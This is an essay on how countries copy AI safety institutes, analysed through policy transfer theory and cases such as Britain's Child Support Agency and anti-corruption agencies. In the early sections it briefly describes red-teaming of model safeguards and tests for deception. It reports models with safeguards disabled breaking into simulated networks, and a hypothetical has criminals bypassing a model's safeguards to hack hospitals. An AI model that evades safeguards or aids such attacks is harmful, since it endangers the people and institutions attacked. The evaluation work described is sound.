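# When AI safety institutions copied from one country fail in another

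## What AI safety institutes do and how they spread

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists such bodies in ten countries and the European Union, and Germany was by then setting up another. The British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year. "AI safety institute" remains the usual term for all these bodies.

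Every founder after the first few could look at earlier institutes. Political scientists call it policy transfer when a government uses knowledge of a policy or institution in one place to build one in another. The originating country is the one whose institution or rule others copy, and the borrowing country is the one that copies it. The EU counts as a country here.

### Frontier models and how an institute tests them

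The institutes deal mainly with frontier models, which the British government defines as highly capable general-purpose models that at least equal "the capabilities of current advanced models" (quoted in Mohanty and Bharadwaj, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). This definition changes as the field advances, so a model that met it in 2023 would not meet it now. In the British institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) conceded that the term is contested and left room for narrow systems, built for one task, that could do great harm. Much of what later founders borrowed comes from that paper.

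An evaluation is a systematic assessment of the properties of an AI system that bear on safety. Can the model help an attacker? Do its safeguards hold? Does it deceive the people operating it? Under its original name, the British AI Safety Institute (2024) described four ways of finding out:

- Automated question sets are broad but shallow. The institute's researchers compared language models on 101 microbiology questions, for example, and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.
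- In red-teaming, experts spend time with a model and try to break its safeguards. The question sets help them decide where to push.
- Human uplift studies measure how much further a person with bad intentions gets with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.
- Agent evaluations cover systems that plan over many steps and use tools such as a web browser.

For example, the UK's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for AI models to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to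 Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models broke through in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

The testers disabled these models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do. A member of the public using the released product, with its safeguards on, might get much less out of them. The test also had no legal pass or fail, because DSIT decided from the start that evaluations would set no conditions for release and that the institute would not certify any system as safe.

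### An institute that tests and a regulator that orders

The British institute lacks a regulator's powers to demand documents, order changes and fine companies that break the law. Its founding paper describes it as "not a regulator" and gives it no responsibility for release decisions, and its staff later described their work as a "secondary check". In October 2026, while the institute was evaluating the newest models, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan appealed to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The government may yet want more than appeals, since Narayan also promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to legislate "wherever necessary".

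The EU's AI Office represents the EU among the institutes, but it also enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, it can require information from developers and apply sanctions. Analysts have disagreed about whether the same label should cover both regulators and bodies without regulatory powers. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from a think tank on AI policy, treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as one cluster of technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from another think tank, CFG, goes further and argues that the AI Office is not an AI safety institute at all, because the European Commission designed it around the AI Act and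 gave it an institute's duties afterwards.

One argument for separating testing from enforcement is that companies lend their unreleased models voluntarily, and may hold back if the testers share an office with people who can penalise those companies. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* against the German plan to start the institute inside two agencies that hold enforcement powers. Wählisch points out that a separate institute can discover a dangerous capability and still be unable to make the company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. Both points seem right, so a government that copies only the British institute gains the ability to find dangers, but another body in that country must have the authority to act on them.

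### From Bletchley to Berlin

The British government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into a permanent AI safety institute that autumn. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the responsible minister to a parliamentary committee, dates the Prime Minister's announcement of the institute to 26 October. The government gave details on 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A day earlier, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had told the summit that the United States would launch its own institute and establish a formal partnership with the British one, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. Her department placed the US institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an existing agency that develops technical standards, according to *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S.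 Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023).

The US announced its institute six days after Britain announced its own, too soon to have learned anything from how the British institute worked in practice. The US institute is therefore better understood as a parallel founding than as a copy.

At the Bletchley summit, twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on AI safety, and eleven countries and the leading AI companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Mohanty and Bharadwaj note that companies had previously only briefed officials on the risks of their models, and report the term "Bletchley effect" for the spread of institutes that followed the summit. Japan set up an institute in February 2024. Singapore designated an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University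 as its institute, the EU put forward its AI Office, and Canada and South Korea announced plans for their own.

On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The signatories commended the work of creating or expanding "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes". They said they intended to make their testing methods compatible, which "may include" steps such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together. They also declared an ambition to form an international network.

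The statement is an annex to a broader declaration by the leaders at the summit, which is worded even more loosely. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders support efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". Neither passage sets a deadline, a budget or a minimum set of functions, so a signatory could meet the commitment by founding a laboratory or just by renaming an office. UKTIN's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, a British notice of the agreement, describes the bodies concerned as "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute". This overstates the similarity, since one was a university centre and another a regulator.

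The network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024. Its members were nine countries and the EU. Germany and Italy were not members, although they had signed the Seoul statement of intent, while Kenya had joined without signing it. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traced these changes before the meeting and noted that the members still had to agree on what they wanted to achieve together. Wählisch's list for 2026 also includes France, Australia, Kenya and India, which had not signed the statement either.

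Germany's National Security Council approved an AI safety institute, DE-AISI, on 8 June 2026. Until then the Federal Office for Information Security, the country's cybersecurity agency, had done what work there was in this area, according to DPA's *Germany to set up AI safety institute* (2026). On 31 August the government announced that the institute would start in Berlin as a virtual body, with staff from that office and the Federal Network Agency. In late October the government told parliament that it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). Germany is therefore still deciding what to borrow from other countries' institutes.

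### Institutes, evaluation regimes and risk rules

Talk of "copying the UK" or "copying the EU" runs together three things that can travel separately.

An institute is an organisation with a legal form, a budget and a staff. An evaluation regime is the set of tests, tools, access agreements and reporting rules used to assess models. A country can adopt much of another's regime without creating a new organisation. The British institute released its testing software, Inspect, as open source, so anyone can run it. Governments share other parts of a regime through bilateral agreements. In April 2024, the UK and the US agreed to develop suites of evaluations, test a publicly accessible model together and exchange staff. A British-Canadian agreement added shared computing resources. Britain and Canada renewed their cooperation in October 2026, with plans to share good practice and explore coordinated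 evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

Risk rules are laws that attach duties to certain models or uses. The best-known example for frontier models is in the EU's AI Act, which places extra requirements on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used in training is called a compute threshold.

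Britain had an institute and a growing evaluation regime without any law of this kind, while the EU had its rules before it had a body it could call an institute. Since the originators developed these parts in different orders, a country that copies one part cannot assume the others will follow.

### Why governments copy

Some governments copy an institute because they want to learn from how it runs. Pralle and colleagues, for example, describe the British institute as an inspiration for the German one and name the features they think made it work: freedom in hiring, access to computing power, an attractive location and a scientific mandate separate from regulation.

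Countries also set up institutes to gain international standing, though officials seldom admit it. When Germany made its decision, Bitkom (2026), the country's digital industry association, welcomed the news because Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France. The countries whose institutes are copied encourage this. At the launch of the British institute, Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, promised "an international standard bearer", as quoted in UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute*. CFG's analysts thought that each country's wish to shape international rules to match its own approach had sped up the founding of institutes, and they considered this competition healthy. Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued that an institute would both keep India in the international conversation and help Indian firms by making their products acceptable across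 markets.

The second argument is about market pressure. CSIS's analysts pointed out that if ten jurisdictions each demand proof of safety by a different measure, compliance becomes inefficient and often prohibitively expensive. Governments therefore have reason to align their tests with those of their trading partners. This pressure is stronger for countries that buy frontier models than for those that build them. American officials had a different commercial interest, because the practices the network agreed on would mostly affect American companies.

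Finally, governments copy because they have promised to. Pralle and colleagues read the German decision as fulfilling the commitment made in Seoul. But Germany signed in May 2024 and acted more than two years later, so the promise was probably not enough by itself. In between, there was a public debate over whether criminals could use Claude Mythos against the country's banks, which Wählisch credits with bringing the issue to wider attention. The scare probably pushed the government to act urgently, in the form it had already promised. However, such motives are hard to establish from outside, and most of the evidence is what ministers and lobbyists chose to say in public.

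A government's motive for copying affects when it considers the job done. One that copies for standing, or to keep a promise as loosely worded as Seoul's, can stop once the new body has a name and a seat in the network, but one that wants to know what the next model can do to its hospitals and banks needs more than that. What conditions must hold for a copied institute, evaluation regime or risk rule to do in the borrowing country what it did in the originating one? Research on policy transfer offers a starting point by describing three common types of failure. In uninformed transfer, the borrower knows too little about the original. In incomplete transfer, it leaves out a part that made the original work. In inappropriate transfer, it takes too little account of how its own circumstances differ.

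## Three ways a copied institution fails, and how to tell them apart

The political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh named these three types of failure. In 1996 they reviewed the scattered research on how governments borrow from one another and organised it by who borrows, what, from where, how closely and under how much pressure. In *Learning from abroad* (2000), they extended the framework and asked why some borrowed policies fail.

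### What governments borrow, and how closely

The 1996 article named six groups that carry policies across borders: elected officials, political parties, civil servants, pressure groups, independent experts and supranational bodies such as the EU. They may copy a policy's goals, an administrative technique, a whole institution or just an idea. They may also learn what to avoid. In an example from Diane Stone's *The Transfer of Policy Failure* (2017), Canadian policymakers had watched the United States protect endangered species with heavy regulation for thirty years and moved towards a law that favoured voluntary measures.

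Dolowitz and Marsh thought that officials looking for policies turn first to their own country's past successes and failures, and then to foreign governments known for innovation in the field. In *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research?* (2011), Benson and Jordan reviewed the framework question by question and found that later researchers had added many more sources of policy, including international organisations, cities and networks of experts.

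The framework has four degrees of closeness to the original. Copying means adopting a policy whole, while emulation means adopting the approach but adjusting the details. A combination mixes elements from several places. Inspiration is the loosest degree, where a foreign example prompts a change that borrows little of its content. A country that runs the British institute's open-source testing software is copying a tool. Singapore's university centre is closer to emulation.

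The pressure on a country to copy a policy ranges from none, when it chooses freely, to compulsion, when another government or an international body forces it to adopt the policy. Pressure can also be indirect, when a country adapts because its economy depends on others that have already done so. The trade argument for aligning AI tests is an example of indirect pressure. Stone (2003) argued in *Transnational Transfer Agents and Global Networks in the 'Internationalisation' of Policy* that a transfer is likely to be shallow when someone imposes it or when little local learning takes place. Nobody forced Germany or Japan to found an AI safety institute, but a government that acts mainly to keep a summit promise may also learn little.

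Dolowitz and Marsh argue that failure becomes more likely if a transfer is uninformed, incomplete or inappropriate. They call a transfer uninformed if the borrower lacks knowledge of how well the original works and why. A transfer is incomplete only if it omits something the original's success at least partly depended on. It is inappropriate if the borrower neglects economic, social, political or ideological differences between the two countries. Stone drops the condition of neglect and calls a transfer inappropriate whenever very different conditions lead to different outcomes. If a government studied the differences carefully but misjudged them, its transfer could be inappropriate by Stone's definition, but perhaps not by Dolowitz and Marsh's.

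### The Child Support Agency

Dolowitz and Marsh illustrated their types with the Child Support Agency, the British body that assessed and collected maintenance from parents living apart from their children. It opened in 1993 to enforce a 1991 act. British ministers had copied the American states in using a standard formula for what an absent parent owed and an official service to pursue the money.

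Britain copied the American child support formula without some of the rules that surrounded it. American judges could depart from the formula where the result would be unjust, while the British agency had almost no discretion to do so until Parliament passed a law allowing some in 1995. American families on welfare also kept the first $50 a month of any support collected. A British mother on Income Support, the main benefit for people without work, lost a pound of benefit for every pound the father paid. His payment left his child no better off, so neither parent had much reason to cooperate. These omissions make the case a possible example of incomplete transfer.

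The two countries also had different aims. Hal Wolman's *Policy Transfer* (2009), a survey of the research for policymakers, summarises Dolowitz and Marsh's argument that the British agency's problems came from this difference. The Americans mainly wanted to respond to the growing number of single parents and draw single mothers back into work, and they concentrated on fathers who had fallen behind or paid nothing. The British government mainly wanted to cut public spending, so its agency concentrated on the fathers whose full payments would save the most in benefits. The case fits the inappropriate type, if a little awkwardly, since a government chooses its aims but not its economy or constitution. Wolman treats a mismatch of goals separately from a mismatch of setting, which seems clearer.

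To tell whether the transfer was also uninformed, a historian would need to establish what ministers knew in 1990 about why the American schemes worked. Dolowitz found suggestive evidence in a related field, where British policymakers studying American welfare-to-work programmes concentrated on Wisconsin, although Utah and Oregon could have taught them some of the drawbacks. Wolman and Karen Mossberger's review of 17 transfer cases found that this is typical. The borrowers mostly had accurate and detailed information about how a programme ran, but most of them had looked at only one country or state. A borrower can therefore know a scheme's rules in detail and still be uninformed about whether it works elsewhere.

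The agency soon drew heavy criticism and bad press, according to the Centre for Public Impact. Parliament amended the scheme in 1995. The Labour government proposed a simpler one in 1999, and Parliament passed it in 2000. To carry out those reforms, the agency restructured all its operations and bought a custom-built computer system, according to the National Audit Office (2006), which audits British public spending. By December 2008 the agency was writing its *report on handover to the Child Maintenance and Enforcement Commission* (2008), the body that replaced it.

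A restructuring or a new computer system can go wrong in any agency, whether or not it copied a foreign model. So the scheme's American origin may help explain the troubles of 1993, but it is a poor explanation for those of the following decade. Bad management of a copied institution can look much like a bad choice of what to copy, and anyone judging the institution long after its founding has to separate the two.

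### From labels to a diagnosis

The types are more useful if each comes with a question, the evidence that would settle it and a remedy.

| Type | Question to ask | Evidence that would answer it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | What did the founders know about how well the original worked, and why? | Documents from before the decision; whom the founders consulted, and whether these included critics; how many countries they compared | Study the original again, including its failures, before changing the copy |
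| Incomplete | Which part did the original depend on that the copy lacks? | What happened in the originating country without that part; how copies that have it perform | Add the part, or something that does the same work |
| Inappropriate | Which local condition stops a part from working as it did in the original? | The part exists and has staff and money, yet has no effect; other borrowers in the same condition report the same | Change the condition, redesign the part, or drop it and meet the need another way |

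The remedies differ, so a wrong diagnosis wastes time and money. Adding a missing part does nothing if local conditions would disable it, and founders who already know what they lack gain nothing from another study trip.

One failure can also belong to two types. Suppose a mid-sized country copies Britain's AI safety institute. Its staff download the British testing software, run it on a newly released model and report that the model gives little help to hackers. Three months later, criminals use the same model to hack into the country's hospitals. An inquiry finds that the institute tested the public version with its safeguards on, and that the criminals bypassed them. The British institute had tested a version with the safeguards disabled, under an agreement with the developer.

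On this evidence the transfer was incomplete, because the country adopted the software without the access agreement. The inquiry then asks the developer to sign one, but the developer declines. It has no office and few customers in the country, and sees no reason to spend its engineers' time on another government's tests. The transfer was therefore also inappropriate, because the British agreement depended on a relationship that the country does not have. The country might do better to ask for the British results or to bargain jointly with its neighbours.

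The developer's answer determined which remedy could work. If it had said yes, the failure would have been only an incomplete transfer. If the founders never knew that the British tested a different version, the transfer was also uninformed, which explains the omission. These two failures probably often occur together, because people seldom copy a part they haven't heard of.

### Do the types explain failure or rename it?

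In 2003 Oliver James and Martin Lodge objected, in *The Limitations of 'Policy Transfer' and 'Lesson Drawing' for Public Policy Research*, that the types relabel failure without explaining it. For example, an analyst applying "incomplete transfer" to the failed Child Support Agency might look for something the Americans had and the British lacked, find the $50 rule and call it crucial. No copy is identical to its original, so the analyst could also find a missing part in a successful copy, but nobody would call that part crucial. If the only evidence that a part mattered is that the copy failed without it, then "it failed because it was incomplete" is circular.

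Benson and Jordan do not answer this. They concede that some of James and Lodge's criticisms, those about the distinction between voluntary and coercive transfer, remain unanswered, but reply that the distinction has stood the test of time. Wide use is weak evidence that a distinction explains anything. They also name James and Lodge when warning against stretching the concept until it reveals "less and less about more and more", and they admit that it remains very difficult to make general statements about transfer, let alone clear predictions.

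Dolowitz and Marsh (2012) came closer to replying in *The Future of Policy Transfer Research*, although they were answering other critics. They wrote that their framework was a heuristic, not a theory, and should be judged by whether other people find it useful. This is a fair defence of a checklist, but it concedes a lot. An investigator can use a checklist to decide where to look, but cannot cite it as the reason an agency failed. They also admitted that they had asked when transfer leads to success without defining success.

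The types could explain more if researchers knew how often incomplete transfers fail compared with complete ones. Finding out would take many cases of both kinds, including successes, but most studies describe a single case, according to *Policy transfer routes* (2018), a systematic review. *Politics, Power and Policy transfer*, a later critique of the field, quotes two specialists who see it "struggling to produce systematic and cumulative knowledge". Statistical comparisons of countries that adopted foreign legal systems come closer to providing the evidence needed.

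An analyst studying a single institution can still avoid this circular reasoning by finding evidence for the cause that does not depend on the failure. In 1996 the US Congress stopped requiring states to let families keep the $50, so researchers can compare payments in the states that dropped the rule with payments in the states that kept it. If payments fell in the states that dropped it, the omission explains some of what happened in Britain. If they did not, the analyst should look for another cause.

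Uninformed transfer is less exposed to the objection because there is a record of what ministers had read and whom they had met by a given date, and it stays the same whether the copy later succeeds or fails. But an uninformed government can still succeed by luck, so showing that the borrower was uninformed does not by itself show that ignorance caused the failure.

### When a copy is meant to be different

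Stone argues, more radically, that officials, consultants and academics reinterpret policies as they move between countries, mix them with material from elsewhere and fit them to existing institutions. Stone calls this translation. One example is China, whose policymakers have long assembled foreign and domestic ideas piece by piece within existing structures. If every borrowed policy changes as it moves, we should expect it to differ from the original, and whether a transfer has failed is "in many respects the wrong question".

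Dolowitz and Marsh had already answered a similar argument from two geographers, Eugene McCann and Kevin Ward. They said that they had never assumed policies move unchanged, and that the geographers were attacking a straw man. Their scale, which runs from copying to inspiration, supports this. But the word "incomplete" encourages people to judge a copy by how closely it resembles the original, and the idea of translation helps correct that. A university centre that finds dangerous capabilities and gets developers to fix them has done the work of an AI safety institute, even if it looks little like the one in London.

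But Stone goes too far in consigning talk of failed transfer "to the dustbin". The same article describes how governments in Europe and Australia kept adopting performance pay for civil servants after assessments had found it largely unsuccessful in the US federal government. That example makes sense only if a policy can fail at its purpose. People who depend on a hospital's computers need to know whether the institute can detect a model capable of attacking those computers, however creatively the policy was reinterpreted.

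Performance pay also shows that the three types don't cover every failure. A government could copy such a scheme completely, into a country much like America, and still fail because the original did not work. The nearest type is uninformed transfer, but it doesn't fit a government that knows about the poor results and copies the scheme anyway for the sake of appearances. The danger of copying something that doesn't work is greater in AI governance, because the early borrowers had almost no results to look at. The Seoul statement came less than seven months after Britain announced its institute.

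### Three kinds of success

If likeness to the original is the wrong standard for judging a copied institution, a borrower needs another one. Dolowitz and Marsh adopted a distinction that Marsh and Allan McConnell drew in 2010 between process, programme and political success.

- Process success means that a government reaches its decision by a legitimate route, with enough support to carry it out and without losing its aims on the way. For an AI safety institute this would include a clear mandate and a budget.
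- Programme success means that the policy does what it was for, at a reasonable cost. The institute finds dangerous capabilities early enough for someone to act, and someone does.
- Political success means that the policy helps the government that adopted it. Ministers gain standing at home or abroad, and the subject stops causing them trouble.

A copied institution can fail in one of these ways and succeed in the others. An institute with a good legal basis, a launch at a summit and a seat in the international network has succeeded in process and politics, even if it has never tested an unreleased model. Development scholars call the general pattern isomorphic mimicry, in which a body copies the outward form of a working institution but can't do its job. The reverse happens when a competent institute embarrasses a minister and loses its funding.

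Dolowitz and Marsh also ask "success for whom?", and the Child Support Agency shows why. When a father in its caseload paid more and the mother lived on Income Support, the government saved money but the child's household gained nothing. The payment met the government's aim of cutting spending but did little for the American aim of helping single mothers into work. A founder should therefore write down whose goals count before choosing what to copy, because afterwards each party will pick the measure that suits it.

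### Using the types in advance

The types are much less open to the charge of circularity if someone applies them before the outcome is known. Wolman proposes three questions for a government that is still deciding whether to copy a policy. Does it face the same problem as the originating country, or at least one that the policy could solve? How successful was the policy there? Does the policy depend on anything in the originating country that is different or missing at home?

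Officials are bad at answering the second question. Wolman and Edward Page asked British urban renewal officials how they judged reports of success from other towns, and many were surprised to be asked. A representative of local authorities summed up the prevailing attitude as "if it works there it must work here". The officials mostly trusted what they saw for themselves and what acquaintances told them, but visitors tend to see a showcase project in the company of the person who runs it.

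Wolman therefore recommends that neutral parties arrange study visits, and that the visits include critics and average sites. He also advises borrowers to look for a "policy translator", someone who knows the policy and both countries well and has no stake in its adoption, and to ask whether a pilot project would have worked under a director of ordinary ability. A government studying the British AI institute could ask whether it would have worked under early leaders with ordinary ability and ordinary industry contacts. It could also talk to developers that have declined to share a model and to researchers who have left the institute, since an official tour is unlikely to include either group.

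The answers are most useful as dated predictions that could prove wrong. Before hiring anyone, the founders of the invented institute could have written that its cyber tests depend on access to models without safeguards, and that developers might refuse because the market is small. They could have added that they would count the plan as failing if no developer agreed to provide access within a year. If the year passed without an agreement, they could change course before an attack on a hospital forced them to. If developers agreed and the tests still missed the danger, the founders would know that access was not the problem and could examine the tests.

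## What copied regulators in other fields show

Britain's AI safety institute is three years old and most of the others are younger, so nobody knows how copies of it turn out in the long run. Governments have been copying legal codes for two centuries and anti-corruption agencies for about fifty years, and those copies have had time to succeed or fail.

Even so, the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. *Policy transfer routes* drew on 180 studies, but its reviewers wanted to explain why governments adopt foreign policies, and they excluded research on the policies' effects after adoption.

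### The transplant effect

One study that did compare outcomes covers whole legal systems. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard asked why law works better in some countries than in others, even though most countries took their formal law from Europe in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Ten of the 49 countries in their sample, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, had developed their law largely at home. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad.

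The study divides these 39 "transplants" into 11 receptive and 28 unreceptive ones. A country counted as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan adapted the law it borrowed. It reorganised its courts in the 1870s, introduced Western rules gradually through case law, drafted codes on the French model and finally chose a German model for its civil code, with room for local custom. Colombia copied the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Its legislators dropped a rule that companies needed state approval while most of Europe still had it, and restored it at the end of the century, when most other countries had relaxed it. The legislative papers contain no reasons for either change.

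To measure how well law worked, Berkowitz and colleagues combined five ratings from 1980 to 1995 into an index of "legality". The ratings covered the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of broken contracts and of seizure by the government. After removing the variables that made no significant difference, they arrived at this equation:

legality = constant − 3.02U − 2.06F + 4.27M

U is 1 for an unreceptive transplant, F is 1 for a country with French law, and M is 1 for a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each is 0 otherwise. The equation accounts for 74% of the variation between countries. An unreceptive transplant scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower than an otherwise similar country. This gap is the transplant effect. Receptive transplants did as well as the countries that had developed their own law.

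So borrowing was not a handicap in itself. The wording of the laws doesn't explain the gap either, since the unreceptive countries had laws about as good on paper as everyone else's. The researchers compared legal protections for shareholders and creditors across the groups and found no significant difference in 19 of 22 comparisons.

Berkowitz and colleagues argue that a good law can work badly when people don't understand its purpose. People don't use such a law, so they don't demand courts that enforce it, and judges and lawyers who don't understand its purpose apply it in ways the drafters never intended. In early twentieth-century China, for example, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses. An AI safety institute could have a similar problem if it published sound test reports that no ministry, hospital or bank knew how to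 use.

The transplant effect held when the researchers reclassified disputed countries, and it grew to 0.87 standard deviations when they used newer ratings from 1997–98. But they put two very different routes to receptiveness in one category. Japan adapted foreign law, whereas settlers in Australia and Canada brought English law with them and took power from the people already living there. Settler colonies also differed from other colonies in many ways besides law, so we can't tell from the regression how much of the benefit came from careful adaptation, the only one of the two routes a government can choose.

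For the same reason, the study's estimate that a receptive Colombia would have had an income of about $3,785 per person in 1994, instead of $1,400, deserves little weight. The more modest practical advice is to borrow from a country with a similar legal heritage, or to invest heavily in information and training before adopting the law.

### Hong Kong's commission and its copies

Anti-corruption agencies resemble AI safety institutes more than legal codes do because, like the institutes, they are specialised bodies that a government can set up quickly and publicise. The most influential model is Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption, which borrowed a good deal from Singapore.

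*Defying institutional failure* (Quah, 2009) describes how Hong Kong came to have an independent anti-corruption commission. In 1968 the anti-corruption branch of Hong Kong's police sent a study team to Singapore and Sri Lanka. The team attributed Singapore's success to having an investigation bureau outside the police. The Hong Kong police rejected that idea and upgraded their own branch instead. In June 1973 Peter Godber, a chief superintendent suspected of corruption, escaped to Britain. The public was furious, and the governor founded the commission in February 1974. The study team had identified the importance of independence from the police more than five years earlier, but it took a scandal to overcome the police's opposition.

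The commission had strong powers from the start. Its officers could inspect bank accounts, search premises, arrest suspects without a warrant and stop them from disposing of property. Civil servants who lived beyond their salaries had to explain where the money came from or face prosecution. The commission also advised departments on closing loopholes and encouraged the public to report bribes.

Tony Kwok, who wrote *National Anti-Corruption Strategy*, worked at the commission for 27 years, rose to deputy commissioner and then became a consultant to other governments. He puts the commission's budget at 0.38% of government spending and that of ineffective agencies elsewhere at under 0.01%. More than 70% of the commission's resources went to investigations, on the theory that people won't report corruption until they have seen powerful offenders caught. A committee drawn mostly from outside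 government reviewed every case to stop officers from abusing their powers or quietly dropping complaints.

Quah compared four Asian agencies. The table combines their 2005 staffing and budgets with each place's score on Transparency International's 2008 corruption index, where 10 is cleanest.

| Agency | Staff | Residents per staff member | Budget per resident | Power to investigate | Corruption score |
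|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 1,194 | 5,863 | $12.14 | Yes | 8.1 |
| Singapore | 81 | 53,086 | $1.79 | Yes | 9.2 |
| Thailand | 924 | 69,481 | $0.36 | Yes | 3.5 |
| South Korea | 205 | 233,171 | $0.37 | No | 5.6 |

South Korea modelled its anti-corruption agency on Hong Kong's but opened it in 2002 without the power to investigate. The agency had to pass complaints about officials to the state auditor or another body, which reported back within 60 days. Civic groups had included an investigative power in their original proposal, but opponents in the National Assembly kept it out. Of the three failure types, this was an incomplete transfer. It was hardly an uninformed one, so more study trips to Hong Kong would not have helped.

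Thailand's agency had the power but too few staff to use it. It opened in 1999 with 346 staff and inherited 1,967 corruption cases and 5,741 asset declarations from its predecessor. In 2005 all nine of its commissioners resigned after the Supreme Court found they had abused their powers by raising their own pay.

Quah attributes the differences mainly to political will, and treats small budgets and missing powers as signs that the will was weak. This is close to circular, because the same budget can't be both the evidence of weak will and its result. The figures also don't fit the argument neatly. Singapore's agency had nearly as many residents per staff member as Thailand's, yet Singapore scored far better. South Korea also did better than Thailand, though its agency had no investigators. Quah acknowledges that Hong Kong and Singapore are small and rich, which makes the job easier, but four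 cases are too few to separate that advantage from the effect of the agencies' design.

Larger samples are more discouraging. *The relationship between anti-corruption agencies, robust enforcement and economic development*, an evidence review for Transparency International (Jenkins, Maslen and Bak, 2021), reports that more than 150 countries had at least one anti-corruption agency by 2015. It cites a study by Mungiu-Pippidi and Dadasov that compared corruption ratings in 99 countries over the ten years before and the ten years after each country founded an agency, and found no significant improvement. These ratings change very little over time, so they could miss real progress, and many governments founded an agency because corruption was already severe. Still, if founding an agency were enough to reduce corruption, some improvement should be visible across 99 countries.

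### Isomorphic mimicry

In *Looking Like a State* (2013), the development scholars Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews used the term "isomorphic mimicry" to explain why governments keep copying institutions even if most copies disappoint. "Isomorphic" comes from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field grow alike as they seek legitimacy. "Mimicry" comes from biology, where a harmless snake can protect itself by looking like a venomous one.

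Donors can easily check whether a new agency has a law, a director and an office, but it is much harder to check whether the agency does its job, so they reward the visible features. A minister who copies the approved model gets money and praise straight away, while one who tries an unfamiliar design has to defend it for years before it shows results. When the copy fails, the usual response is another reform of the same kind. The new agency may also receive duties far beyond its capacity and collapse under them, which the three scholars call premature load bearing.

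Part of their evidence is the gap between rules and practice. In 2010 Andrews compared assessments of public finance in 31 African countries and found that governments were better at drawing up budgets than carrying them out, and that practice lagged behind laws and procedures. The three also projected ratings of state capability forward and concluded that some weak states, at their recent pace, would need centuries to catch up with strong ones, though such projections are crude. Mimicry would produce a gap between rules and practice, but so would a shortage of money or trained staff.

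Showing mimicry also requires evidence that governments benefit from having an institution even when it doesn't do its job. There is some evidence of this for anti-corruption agencies. GI ACE, a research programme on corruption, notes that the World Bank and other international bodies vigorously promoted these agencies in Africa in the 1990s and early 2000s. Johnston and Fritzen, cited by Jenkins and colleagues, argue that founding one is a cheap and conspicuous way for a government to display "ostensible or real commitment". Countries hoping to join the EU had similar incentives. Stone (2012) notes in *Transfer and translation of policy* that candidate countries passed new laws to match EU standards even when they lacked the capacity to carry them out.

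AI summits can reward form in much the same way. Anyone can see when a government joins the network of institutes, but outsiders can't easily judge its testing, especially if the results for unreleased models stay confidential. An institute with no results may simply be new. One way to tell is to ask whether its funders and foreign partners would notice within a year if it stopped testing but kept its staff, website and membership. If they wouldn't, they are rewarding it for appearances.

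### Copies that worked

Some copied anti-corruption agencies have done well. Jenkins and colleagues single out Latvia's, which has investigated high-level suspects and enjoys strong public support. Between 2012 and 2020, Latvia's corruption score rose by eight points to 57, on a scale where 100 is least corrupt. Croatia founded its bureau in the early 2000s while negotiating to join the EU. The bureau concentrated on investigation and prosecution, and won thousands of convictions, including that of a former prime minister. An agency created under outside pressure can therefore still be effective. It seems to matter whether the outsiders keep asking about cases after the law has passed, though two successes are not enough to establish that.

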